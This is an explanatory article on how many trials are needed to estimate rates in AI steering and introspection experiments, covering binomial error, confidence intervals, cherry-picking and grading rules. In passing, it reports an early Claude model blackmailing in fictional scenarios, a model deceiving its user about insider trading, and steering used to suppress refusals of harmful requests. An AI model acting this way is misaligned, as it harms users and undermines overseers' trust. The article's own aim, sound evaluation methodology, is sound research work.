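# How many trials are needed to estimate a rate in AI interpretability and steering evaluations

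## Steering experiments and the rates they estimate

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. One of its main experimental tools is activation steering, which changes what a language model writes by altering its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. The result is often a rate. For example, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early version of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in a set of fictional office scenarios. Steering with a pattern associated with desperation raised that rate, and steering with a pattern associated with calm lowered it. Any such percentage comes from a finite number of runs, and a second batch of runs would have given a somewhat different percentage. The size of the difference depends mainly on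 the number of runs, so anyone planning or judging such an experiment has to ask how many are enough.

### Building and adding a steering vector

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that appears in many steering studies, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A steering vector for this model is also a list of 4,096 numbers, which represents a direction in the space of activations. The experimenter adds it to the activations during the run to change the output, and later layers use the altered values.

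The vector usually comes from a contrast between prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour of interest and the other shows its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter already filled in. One question of this type, which Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses as an illustration, offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. The two runs differ by a single letter, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other cancels nearly everything to do with the wording and leaves, roughly, the difference between a short-sighted choice and a patient one. Any single difference is noisy, and averaging over N pairs gives a cleaner direction:

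v = (1/N) × Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here a(xᵢ⁺) stands for the activations on the i-th question with the answer that shows the behaviour, and a(xᵢ⁻) for the activations with the opposite answer. Braun settled on 250 pairs per vector. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) used about 700 in *TopoSteer*, and call this mean-difference method the dominant recipe. Some concepts, such as "dust" or "poetry", have no natural opposite, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations on a request to talk about the word and subtracted the average activations on the same request with other words in its place.

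To steer, the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activations a at that layer with

a′ = a + αv

where α is the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector before the addition. Both choices matter a great deal. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering at early layers did almost nothing, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers left the model further from the target behaviour than no steering at all. Strength has a usable window too. In Lindsey's experiments, where the model had to say whether it noticed a concept that the experimenter had injected, weak steering mostly produced denials. Very strong steering produced replies so full of the concept that they no longer addressed the question, and eventually garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best.

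Those numbers are not comparable between studies. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, rescale every vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength, whereas Nguyen and colleagues add the raw mean difference, so a strength of 4 can be a large push in one paper and a small one in another. Researchers generally choose the layer and strength by trying many values. *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes a search over every second layer in the middle of the model and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, which keeps the pair that performs best on separate validation prompts. A reported rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, vector, layer and strength.

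### Grading the output

Researchers then score each steered output as a yes or a no. If the prompt forces a one-word answer, they can do this without a judge. Hahami and colleagues, for example, compared the scores (logits) that the model assigned to "YES" and "NO" as its next word. Free text needs a judge, usually another language model. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4, which counted a reply as a success only if it claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before writing the concept word, and was coherent.

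Many steering studies report averages of continuous scores rather than yes-or-no rates. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability that the model assigns to the answer matching the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or modification, that average rose from 0.57 to 0.83 over 50 test questions when they steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Braun uses differences between logits. The error in such averages depends on how much the scores vary from question to question. The error is simpler to calculate for a yes-or-no outcome, because the rate alone determines the variation.

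A trial is one output from one prompt under one condition, graded yes or no. The rate is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population of prompts and samples is graded yes. The definition includes samples because language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can give a yes on one run and a no on the next. It includes a population because the experimenter wants to know the rate across a larger set of prompts than the ones tested. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions.

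### The binomial model

Take a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey steered the model Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it whether it detected an injected thought. The detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, so nine successes. Suppose that every trial had the same probability p of coming out yes, and that the outcome of one trial had no bearing on any other. The count k of successes in n trials then follows the binomial distribution:

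P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The powers of p and 1 − p give the probability of any particular sequence with k successes, and the fraction in front is the number of such sequences. The natural estimate of p is k/n, here 9/50 = 0.18.

The standard error says how far such an estimate typically lands from the true rate. It takes only a few lines to derive. A single trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent trials add, so the count has variance np(1 − p). Turning the count into a rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

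SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice p is unknown, so the observed rate replaces it, as in Miller's version of the formula. For nine successes in 50 trials, the standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 50) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

That is a lot for an estimate of 18%. To see how much, suppose the true rate were exactly 18% and many laboratories ran the same 50-trial experiment. The binomial formula gives the spread of their results:

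| Successes in 50 trials | Rate the laboratory would report | Share of laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 10% or less | 9% |
| 6 to 8 | 12% to 16% | 35% |
| 9 | 18% | 15% |
| 10 to 12 | 20% to 24% | 31% |
| 13 or more | 26% or more | 10% |

Only about one laboratory in seven would report exactly the true rate, and two laboratories picked at random would get the same count about one time in ten. Nearly one in five would report either 10% or less, or 26% or more. A range must run from 4 to 14 successes, or 8% to 28%, to include at least 95% of the laboratories. With 50 trials each, chance alone may explain why one paper reports 12% and another 24%, though a reader might well look for a reason that the second team's vector worked twice as well.

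More trials reduce the error in an estimated rate, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of trials. If the true rate is 18%, the number of yeses in 50 trials typically differs from the expected 9 by about 2.7, which is an error of 5.4 points in the rate. In 200 trials, it typically differs from the expected 36 by about 5.4. This difference only doubles when the number of trials quadruples, because chance runs of yeses and noes partly cancel, so the error in the rate halves to 2.7 points. Halving it again, to 1.4 points, takes 800 trials. Miller gives a larger example, in which an invented model scores 65.5% on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

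All of this assumes that trials are independent and have the same probability of a yes. Steering experiments break independence when they reuse the same prompt or concept in many trials, as in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), where 61,575 trials on one model came from 821 concepts, each injected at 15 layers and 5 strengths. The probabilities also differ because some prompts and concepts respond to steering much more readily than others, and Braun notes that on some prompts steering pushes the answer the wrong way. Reusing prompts causes problems, sometimes serious ones. Unequal probabilities alone cause none if every trial draws a new prompt at random from the population, because each trial then has the same chance of a yes, equal to the population average.

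### What a confidence interval means

The table shows which counts a known rate would produce, but an experimenter has a count and needs to estimate the rate. One way is to try candidate rates and see which fit. If the true rate were 5%, nine or more successes in 50 trials would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. If it were 40%, nine or fewer would be just as rare. Rates of 10% and 30% are harder to rule out, because nine or more successes occur about 6% of the time at 10%, and nine or fewer occur about 4% of the time at 30%. Nine successes in 50 trials is therefore fairly consistent with any true rate from about 10% to about 30%.

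A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method designed so that, over repeated experiments, a stated share of its intervals, usually 95%, contain the true rate. Coverage is the share that actually do. It may be lower than the stated share if the method's formula is only an approximation or if the trials violate its assumptions. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, recount that he meant them as a guide to how to act over the long run, and explicitly not as reasoning about whether a particular parameter value is true.

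The 95% describes how often intervals computed the same way would contain the true rate across very many studies, if all the assumptions hold. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common error the claim that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside one computed interval, such as 10% to 30%, since the true rate is either in that interval or not. About 95 in 100 of the imagined laboratories would compute an interval that includes the true rate of 18%. A laboratory that counted three successes would, by any of the usual methods, compute an interval that ends below 18%, and it could not tell from its own data that the interval was wrong.

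The distinction matters in practice. If a dozen large experiments had already put the rate for similar models near 2%, and a new experiment with 50 trials gave a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 30%, a sensible reader would not be 95% sure that the true rate lay in that interval, because it takes no account of the earlier experiments. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants, and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. One common misreading was to treat a confidence interval as a probability statement about the true value.

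A 95% Bayesian credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability for anyone who accepts the prior distribution, which is the meaning people want an interval to have. The prior describes how plausible each possible rate was before the experiment, and the interval is calculated after updating the prior with the data.

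## From a striking transcript to an evaluation set

Many readers first see a steering result as a transcript. Lindsey displays a memorable one from a single trial, in which he steered Claude Opus 4.1 with a vector contrasting a prompt in capital letters with a control prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. Without the vector, it answered that it did not detect one.

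### What one transcript establishes

One transcript supports the claim that a particular model, vector, layer and strength can produce a certain kind of output. It provides very little information about the rate, which is how often that kind of output occurs across a stated population of prompts and samples.

Suppose someone plans a single trial, runs it, and gets a yes. The usual 95% interval excludes any rate at which a result at least as extreme would have less than a 2.5% chance. A rate of p produces one yes in one trial with probability p, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Three yeses in three trials have probability p³, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.29, so the interval still runs from 29% to 100%. Ten yeses in ten trials would raise the lower end only to 69%.

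Even these wide ranges assume that the experimenter would have reported the trials however they came out. Someone who publishes a transcript has usually picked it from several. If an outcome has rate p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

| True rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
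|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A researcher who makes ten attempts at an outcome with a 10% rate is about as likely to get at least one transcript of it as one who makes a thousand attempts at an outcome with a 0.1% rate. A reader cannot tell from the transcript which of these happened. The attempts include every vector, layer, strength and wording that someone tried and dropped, and few people count those.

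A single transcript can also make steering look weaker than it is. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sighted choices and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would prefer "the latter option", which made the steering look as if it had failed. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so a second run could easily have gone the other way.

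*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in research on animal language in the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could compose new phrases. Nobody had estimated how often an apt pair of signs would appear by chance among all the signs she made. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals also relies too heavily on selected examples. They add that a careful disclaimer in the original paper does not stop later writers from citing the example as firm evidence.

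### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

Lindsey calls his examples "intentionally cherry-picked", meaning that he did not choose the contrasting prompts or the steering strengths at random. He sampled the responses at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it always takes the word with the highest score, so the same input should give the same text every time. Each setting therefore gives only one response, and all the selection was in the choice of prompts and steering strengths. Lindsey remarks that the examples were not especially hard to find, which suggests a rate well above 1%, but estimating the rate would require knowing how many attempts he made.

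The systematic test removed most of this freedom. Lindsey randomly selected 50 words and built a vector for each using the same method. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. For each combination of model, layer and strength (1, 2, 4 or 8), he ran 50 trials at temperature 1. At the best combination, with a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Picking the best combination tends to overstate the rate.

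Around this figure Lindsey reports several other counts, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Vector | Question put to the model | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Do you detect an injected thought? | Reports it and names the concept | about 20% of 50 |
| None | Do you detect an injected thought? | Reports an injected thought | 0 of 100 |
| Random | Do you detect an injected thought? | Reports an injected thought | 9 of 100 |
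| Concept | The same, but if not, talk about any concept | Detects the injected thought | 18% of 50 |
| None | Are you experiencing anything unusual? | Answers yes | 20% |
| Concept | Are you experiencing anything unusual? | Answers yes | 42% of 50 |
| Concept | Are you experiencing anything unusual? | Suggests introspection | 2 of 50 |

The 0 in 100 comes from Anthropic's released models, and it matters more than any transcript. If the model had claimed an injection on a fifth of the control trials too, the successes would have meant much less. (A count of zero still allows a true rate of a few percent.)

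The 9 in 100 is harder to use because subtracting it from the 20% would mix two outcomes and two strengths. A random vector stands for no known concept, so the model cannot name it correctly, and claiming to detect it has to count as a success. Lindsey also had to make the random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, whereas the 20% comes from strength 2.

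A concept vector might simply make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought would be one way to bring it up. The altered prompt tested this by letting the model talk about any concept after answering no, so it could mention the concept without claiming to detect a thought. The rate hardly changed, at 18%, though 50 trials were too few to reveal a moderate fall.

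With the question about unusual experiences, the vector roughly doubled the share of yes answers, from 20% to 42%. The 20% without the vector is unrelated to the 20% in the main experiment and shows how readily the model says yes to a vague question. Only 4% of the same 50 steered answers hinted at introspection, so a writer could truthfully report either a 42% rate of unusual experiences or a 4% rate of possible introspection.

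The main figure may rest on one trial per word, since there are 50 words and 50 trials, and Lindsey refers to "50 random concepts" in the main text. In the appendix, however, he describes randomly sampling the vectors from the list for each combination of settings. If he drew from the full list for every trial, some words were repeated, and 50 trials would cover about 32 different words on average. Either way, most words had one trial or none at the best setting, so the 20% could mean that the model detects every word a fifth of the time, or that it always detects ten of the words and never the other forty.

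Repeated samples can separate those cases. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Gemma-3-27B, an open model that takes images as well as text, and drew five samples for each of 150 concepts. The model succeeded in 32% of the samples. If every concept had the same chance of success, about 128 of the 150 would have had at least one success. Only 70 did, so some concepts are much easier for the model than others.

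### Five decisions to write down before counting

To turn a transcript into a rate, the experimenter has to settle what the trials are and what counts as a yes. For a concept-injection study, the plan might read:

- Population: common nouns from a published list, each combined with one of ten wordings of the question.
- Sampling rule: 200 nouns drawn at random, one random wording for each, one output at temperature 1, with the layer and strength already chosen on other nouns.
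- Grading rule: yes if the output reports an injected thought and names the noun or a synonym, in that order.
- Control condition: the same wordings with no vector, and again with a random vector of equal length.
- Incoherent outputs: graded no, with a separate count.

The plan has to come before the counting because every choice in it can change the measured rate. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues varied many of these choices on one model, Gemma-3-27B. They showed it a plain grey image, injected a concept, and asked it to name the main object in the image, say whether an injected thought was present, and name the thought in one word. A trial counted as a success if the model reported the injection and named the concept without claiming to see that concept. All the rates below come from the same layer and steering strength.

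| Choice | Rate |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, all 150 concepts | 34.7% |
| Counting any report of an injection, whatever the name | 44.7% |
| Requiring the exact word as the name | 31.3% |
| Using only 36 concepts that also appear in a set of photographs | 41.7% |
| Counting a concept if any of five samples succeeds | 46.7% |
| Dropping the sentence that says injected thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% |
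| Showing an unrelated object in place of the grey image | 2.7% |
| Asking about the injection before asking about the image | 0% |

An experimenter who chose the definitions after seeing the outputs could report almost any rate from 0% to 47% without misstating a number.

Prompt wording changes the rate more than anything else in the table, and an experiment with a single wording cannot detect this no matter how many trials it runs. Lindsey lists his reliance on one or a few prompt templates as a limitation. His 20% is the rate for one population, words from one list under one prompt. The kind of word also matters. When he tested 50 items from each of five categories, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and his cherry-picked examples also used mostly abstract concepts.

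The format of the question can also change the result. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to itself and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when given lettered options, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. A rate measured with multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary conversation.

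**The sampling rule** has to specify when to stop. Running trials until the effect first appears, then reporting one success in that many attempts, overstates the rate on average. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rates average about 26%, because early successes give very high figures (one in one, one in two) and late ones cannot go below zero to balance them. Fixing the number of trials in advance removes this bias. The rule should also keep the prompts used for tuning separate from those used for the final count, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did by choosing the layer and strength on 50 concepts and holding back the other 100.

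The same model can look successful or unsuccessful depending on whether the grading rule requires it to name the injected concept or only to report an injection. Qwen3-VL-8B, another model in that study, reported 61% of the concept injections but gave the exact name in only 3% of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* likewise found that models often detect an injection but guess the wrong concept, commonly "apple".

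Loose definitions can also count the wrong behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of models cheating at chess because its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones. A yes-or-no grade can also miss a real effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that Lindsey's 20% may substantially understate what models detect, because in an open model the relevant information appeared in the middle layers and weakened before the output. That is a good reason to measure internal signals too and report them separately, but 20% can still be the right rate for written answers.

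Each control tests a mundane explanation for a positive result. Trials with no vector show whether the model reports an injected thought anyway, which was a problem for some of the Claude variants that Anthropic trained to avoid refusals. Trials with a random vector show whether any disturbance produces the same report. To check whether concept vectors push the model towards saying yes, Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The share of yes answers did not rise. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked for ordinary steering by injecting the concept but asking only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of those trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about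 injected thoughts.

A control also has to resemble the situation that the claim is about. When nothing was injected, the model InternVL3.5-8B never reported an injection on the plain grey image, but it reported one every time on pictures of objects, often naming an association such as "ripe" for an apple. If the grey image had been the only control, the model's false-positive rate would have appeared to be zero.

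**Incoherent outputs.** Strong steering can produce garbled text, so the choice of how to count incoherent outputs affects steered trials far more than unsteered ones. Suppose that of 100 steered outputs, 30 report an injected thought, 30 deny one and 40 make no sense. Counting the nonsense as failure gives a rate of 30%. Excluding it gives 30 of 60, or 50%. Defining success as not denying an injected thought would count the nonsense as success and give 70%.

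That last case arises in studies that try to stop models refusing harmful requests, where any output other than a refusal may count as a success. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) screens for it by treating an output as degenerate if a single token makes up more than 40% of it or if too few of its tokens are distinct. A repeated phrase can still pass a test based only on the most common token, because no single token dominates.

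Excluding incoherent outputs changes the population being measured. The steered group keeps only the trials in which the model stayed coherent, while the unsteered group keeps nearly all of its trials. In the extreme case, no steered trials are left. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports combinations of model and test in which every answer failed to parse, so no rate could be calculated. Lindsey's judge and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues both count such outputs as failures. This keeps every trial in the denominator, but a low rate may then mean either that the model noticed nothing or that it could no longer write an answer. Publishing the number of incoherent outputs lets readers distinguish these cases and recalculate the rate under another rule.

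### What transcripts are good for

One genuine transcript is still enough to refute a claim that a model never does something. If the behaviour is harmful enough, one transcript may also be enough for a developer to start investigating. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a model deceived its user about insider trading. The study draws no conclusion about how likely this is and presents its single scenario as an "existence proof". Lindsey uses the same phrase for an experiment in which he injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. In separate prompts, he asked the model which word it was thinking about and asked it to repeat the sentence, and a success required correct answers to both. The Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately", so he did not claim that the ability was general.

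Transcripts also reveal failures that nobody would have thought to define. With the vector for "ocean", one reply denied detecting any injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had plainly affected the text, but the denial was still wrong. With the vector for "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting anything, then used the word, and only then said it had detected a thought. It could have inferred the thought from the word in its own answer. Lindsey's instructions to the judge give examples of this kind of reply and exclude them, but a rule that checked only for a yes and the right word would have accepted them.

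Someone has to check a grading rule by reading outputs, and a random sample of those it accepted and rejected is better for this than the most impressive ones. For *Did I See It or Think It?*, one author labelled 307 pairs of concepts and answers without seeing the automatic grades. The automatic rule, which compared the meanings of words, had accepted "loyalty" as a match for "dog". Only 64% of the pairs it accepted in this audit were true matches. Requiring the exact word removed such errors but rejected "cacti" for "cactus".

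When successes are few, how a reader judges a single reply can change the result. Lindsey prints both replies to the question about unusual experiences that he counted as suggesting introspection. One, with "amphitheaters" injected, describes grand concert halls or amphitheatres within the model's processing. The other, with "memories" injected, says that "there's something happening with memory" and describes different textures of remembering. A stricter reader might reject the second as something a model would say about itself even without the injection, which would lower the rate from 4% to 2%.

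## Computing a confidence interval from a count

Several formulas turn a count of k yeses in n trials into a 95% confidence interval. All of them assume that the trials are independent. For Lindsey's nine detections in 50 trials, they give similar intervals, with lower ends between 7.4% and 9.8% and upper ends between 28.6% and 31.4%. The choice of formula matters much more when k is close to 0 or n, where the formula in most textbooks fails.

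### The Wald interval

The textbook formula, known as the Wald interval or the normal approximation, is

p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

where p̂ = k/n is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the observed rates of large experiments roughly follow a bell-shaped normal curve around the true rate. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For nine of 50 the standard error is 5.4 points, so the half-width is 10.6 points and the interval runs from 7.4% to 28.6%, with the observed 18% in the middle.

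The problem comes from calculating the standard error at the observed rate. A laboratory that happens to see too few successes gets an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so its interval is too short. If none or all of the n trials succeed, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, at 0% or 100%.

Low counts also push the lower end below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this happens whenever p̂ is below z²/(n + z²). With 14 or more trials, that means one, two or three successes. Lindsey counted 2 of 50 replies as suggesting introspection, which gives an interval of −1.4% to 9.4%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results on a tool-use test with 20 questions, where some models' intervals had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Cutting the interval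 off at zero removes the impossible values but leaves the upper end too low.

### The Wilson interval

The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a remedy in 1927. His method uses the same normal curve but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at the observed rate. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of that candidate's own standard errors:

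|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Statisticians call this comparison the score test, and keeping every rate that passes is called inverting the test. Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0

Its two roots are the ends of the interval:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z / (n + z²)] × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

For nine of 50, with z² = 3.84, the steps are:

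1. The denominator n + z² is 53.84, and k + z²/2 is 9 + 1.92 = 10.92.
2. The centre is 10.92 / 53.84 = 0.203.
3. Under the root, 9 × 41 / 50 = 7.38, plus 0.96, makes 8.34, whose square root is 2.888.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 2.888 / 53.84 = 0.105.
5. The interval is 0.203 ± 0.105, or 9.8% to 30.8%.

We can check the interval against the definition. If the true rate were 9.8%, the standard error would be 4.2 points, so the observed 18% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 30.8%, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and 18% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval extends further above 18% than below because the standard error grows as the true rate rises toward 50%.

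Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, rewrites the centre of Wilson's interval as a weighted average of the observed rate p̂ and one half, with weights n and z². This is the rate the experimenter would have observed after adding z² = 3.84 imaginary trials, half of them successes. Adding them moves the centre 2.3 points towards 50% here, and would move it 0.15 points with 800 trials. It also keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when there are no successes. For two successes in 50 trials, Wilson's formula gives 1.1% to 13.5%.

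Alan Agresti and Brent Coull simplified this in 1998 by rounding 3.84 to 4. They add two successes and two failures to the data, then apply the Wald formula. Nine of 50 becomes 11 of 54, or 20.4%, with an interval of 9.6% to 31.1%. The lower end can still fall below zero at very low counts. For one of 50, it is −0.6%.

### The Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would:

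Σ (from j = k to n) [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × p_Lʲ × (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

Σ (from j = 0 to k) [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × p_Uʲ × (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

For k = 9 and n = 50, the solutions are 8.6% and 31.4%. At k = 0 the lower end is 0%, and at k = n the upper end is 100%.

Software solves these equations with the beta distribution, which covers rates from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the rate below which a fraction q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the interval runs from B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k) (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*).

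The usual Bayesian intervals start from a Beta(a, b) prior, which adds a to the count of successes and b to the count of failures. After k successes in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(k + a, n − k + b), and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½ and puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. For nine successes in 50 trials, the mean of the updated distribution is 10/52 = 19.2% with the uniform prior and 9.5/51 = 18.6% with the Jeffreys prior.

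| Method | Interval for 9 of 50 | Midpoint | Length in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.4% to 28.6% | 18.0% | 21.3 |
| Wilson | 9.8% to 30.8% | 20.3% | 21.0 |
| Agresti–Coull | 9.6% to 31.1% | 20.4% | 21.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.6% to 31.4% | 20.0% | 22.9 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 9.8% to 30.9% | 20.3% | 21.0 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 9.3% to 30.3% | 19.8% | 21.0 |

The Wald interval is about as long as the others but is two points lower. The Jeffreys interval lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that it always does. Thulin found that the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for k successes in n trials equals the lower limit from a uniform prior for k − 1 successes in n − 1 trials.

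### How often each interval contains the true rate

For a known true rate, working out the coverage takes no simulation. It is enough to list the counts whose interval contains that rate and add up their binomial probabilities. With 50 trials and a true rate of 18%, the Wald interval contains 18% for every count from 5 to 15, and 94.8% of laboratories would get one of those counts. The same calculation for other methods and rates gives:

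| True rate, 50 trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| 18% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| 4% | 86.7% | 95.1% | 98.6% |

At a true rate of 4%, 13% of laboratories would see no successes, and the Wald formula would give each of them an interval from 0% to 0%. These account for nearly all of the Wald intervals that exclude the true rate.

The Wald interval's coverage does not improve steadily with more trials. At a true rate of 50%, the interval covers the true rate 95.1% of the time with 17 trials but 91.9% with 40. Counts are whole numbers, so a small shift in an endpoint can change coverage by the full probability of a count. With 40 trials, a count of 14 gives an interval that ends at 49.8%, just below the true rate. A count of 26 misses by the same margin on the other side, and the two counts together occur 4.2% of the time. Brown, Cai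 and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this coverage "chaotic" and warn that textbook rules for when the formula is safe cannot be trusted. One such rule requires at least ten expected successes and ten expected failures, and the 40-trial example meets it with twenty of each.

Someone planning an evaluation does not know the true rate, so it helps to average an interval's coverage over many possible rates. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. They repeated this with five random seeds. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Shortening a correct 95% interval by 9%, from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 1.78, would reduce its coverage by about the same amount. Coverage for the Wilson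 and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to 95% at every number of trials.

This design favours the uniform prior, because a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction when the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested rates drawn from narrower distributions and rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The uniform-prior intervals were then somewhat too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of trials increased.

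Arawjo (2026) ran a harder test in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulating up to 100 trials at each of 12 true rates from 2% to 98%. Seven of the rates were within ten points of 0% or 100%, and each combination of rate and number of trials was repeated 2,000 times. Arawjo also drew small random samples from real language models' results on large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the true rate.

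| Method | Average coverage, simulated | Worst combination | Average length in points | Average coverage, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

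In the simulations, the Wald interval's average coverage rose from 69% with 15 trials to 91% with 100. These averages depend on the mix of rates, which is why they are lower than the 92.5% from uniformly drawn rates. However, the methods ranked in much the same order on real benchmark results. Wilson and Jeffreys were nearly tied. On a score that adds a penalty for misses to the interval's length, Jeffreys did slightly better in the simulations and Wilson slightly better on the real results. Arawjo chose Wilson to be consistent with the other non-Bayesian methods in a software package, but Jeffreys would work just as well.

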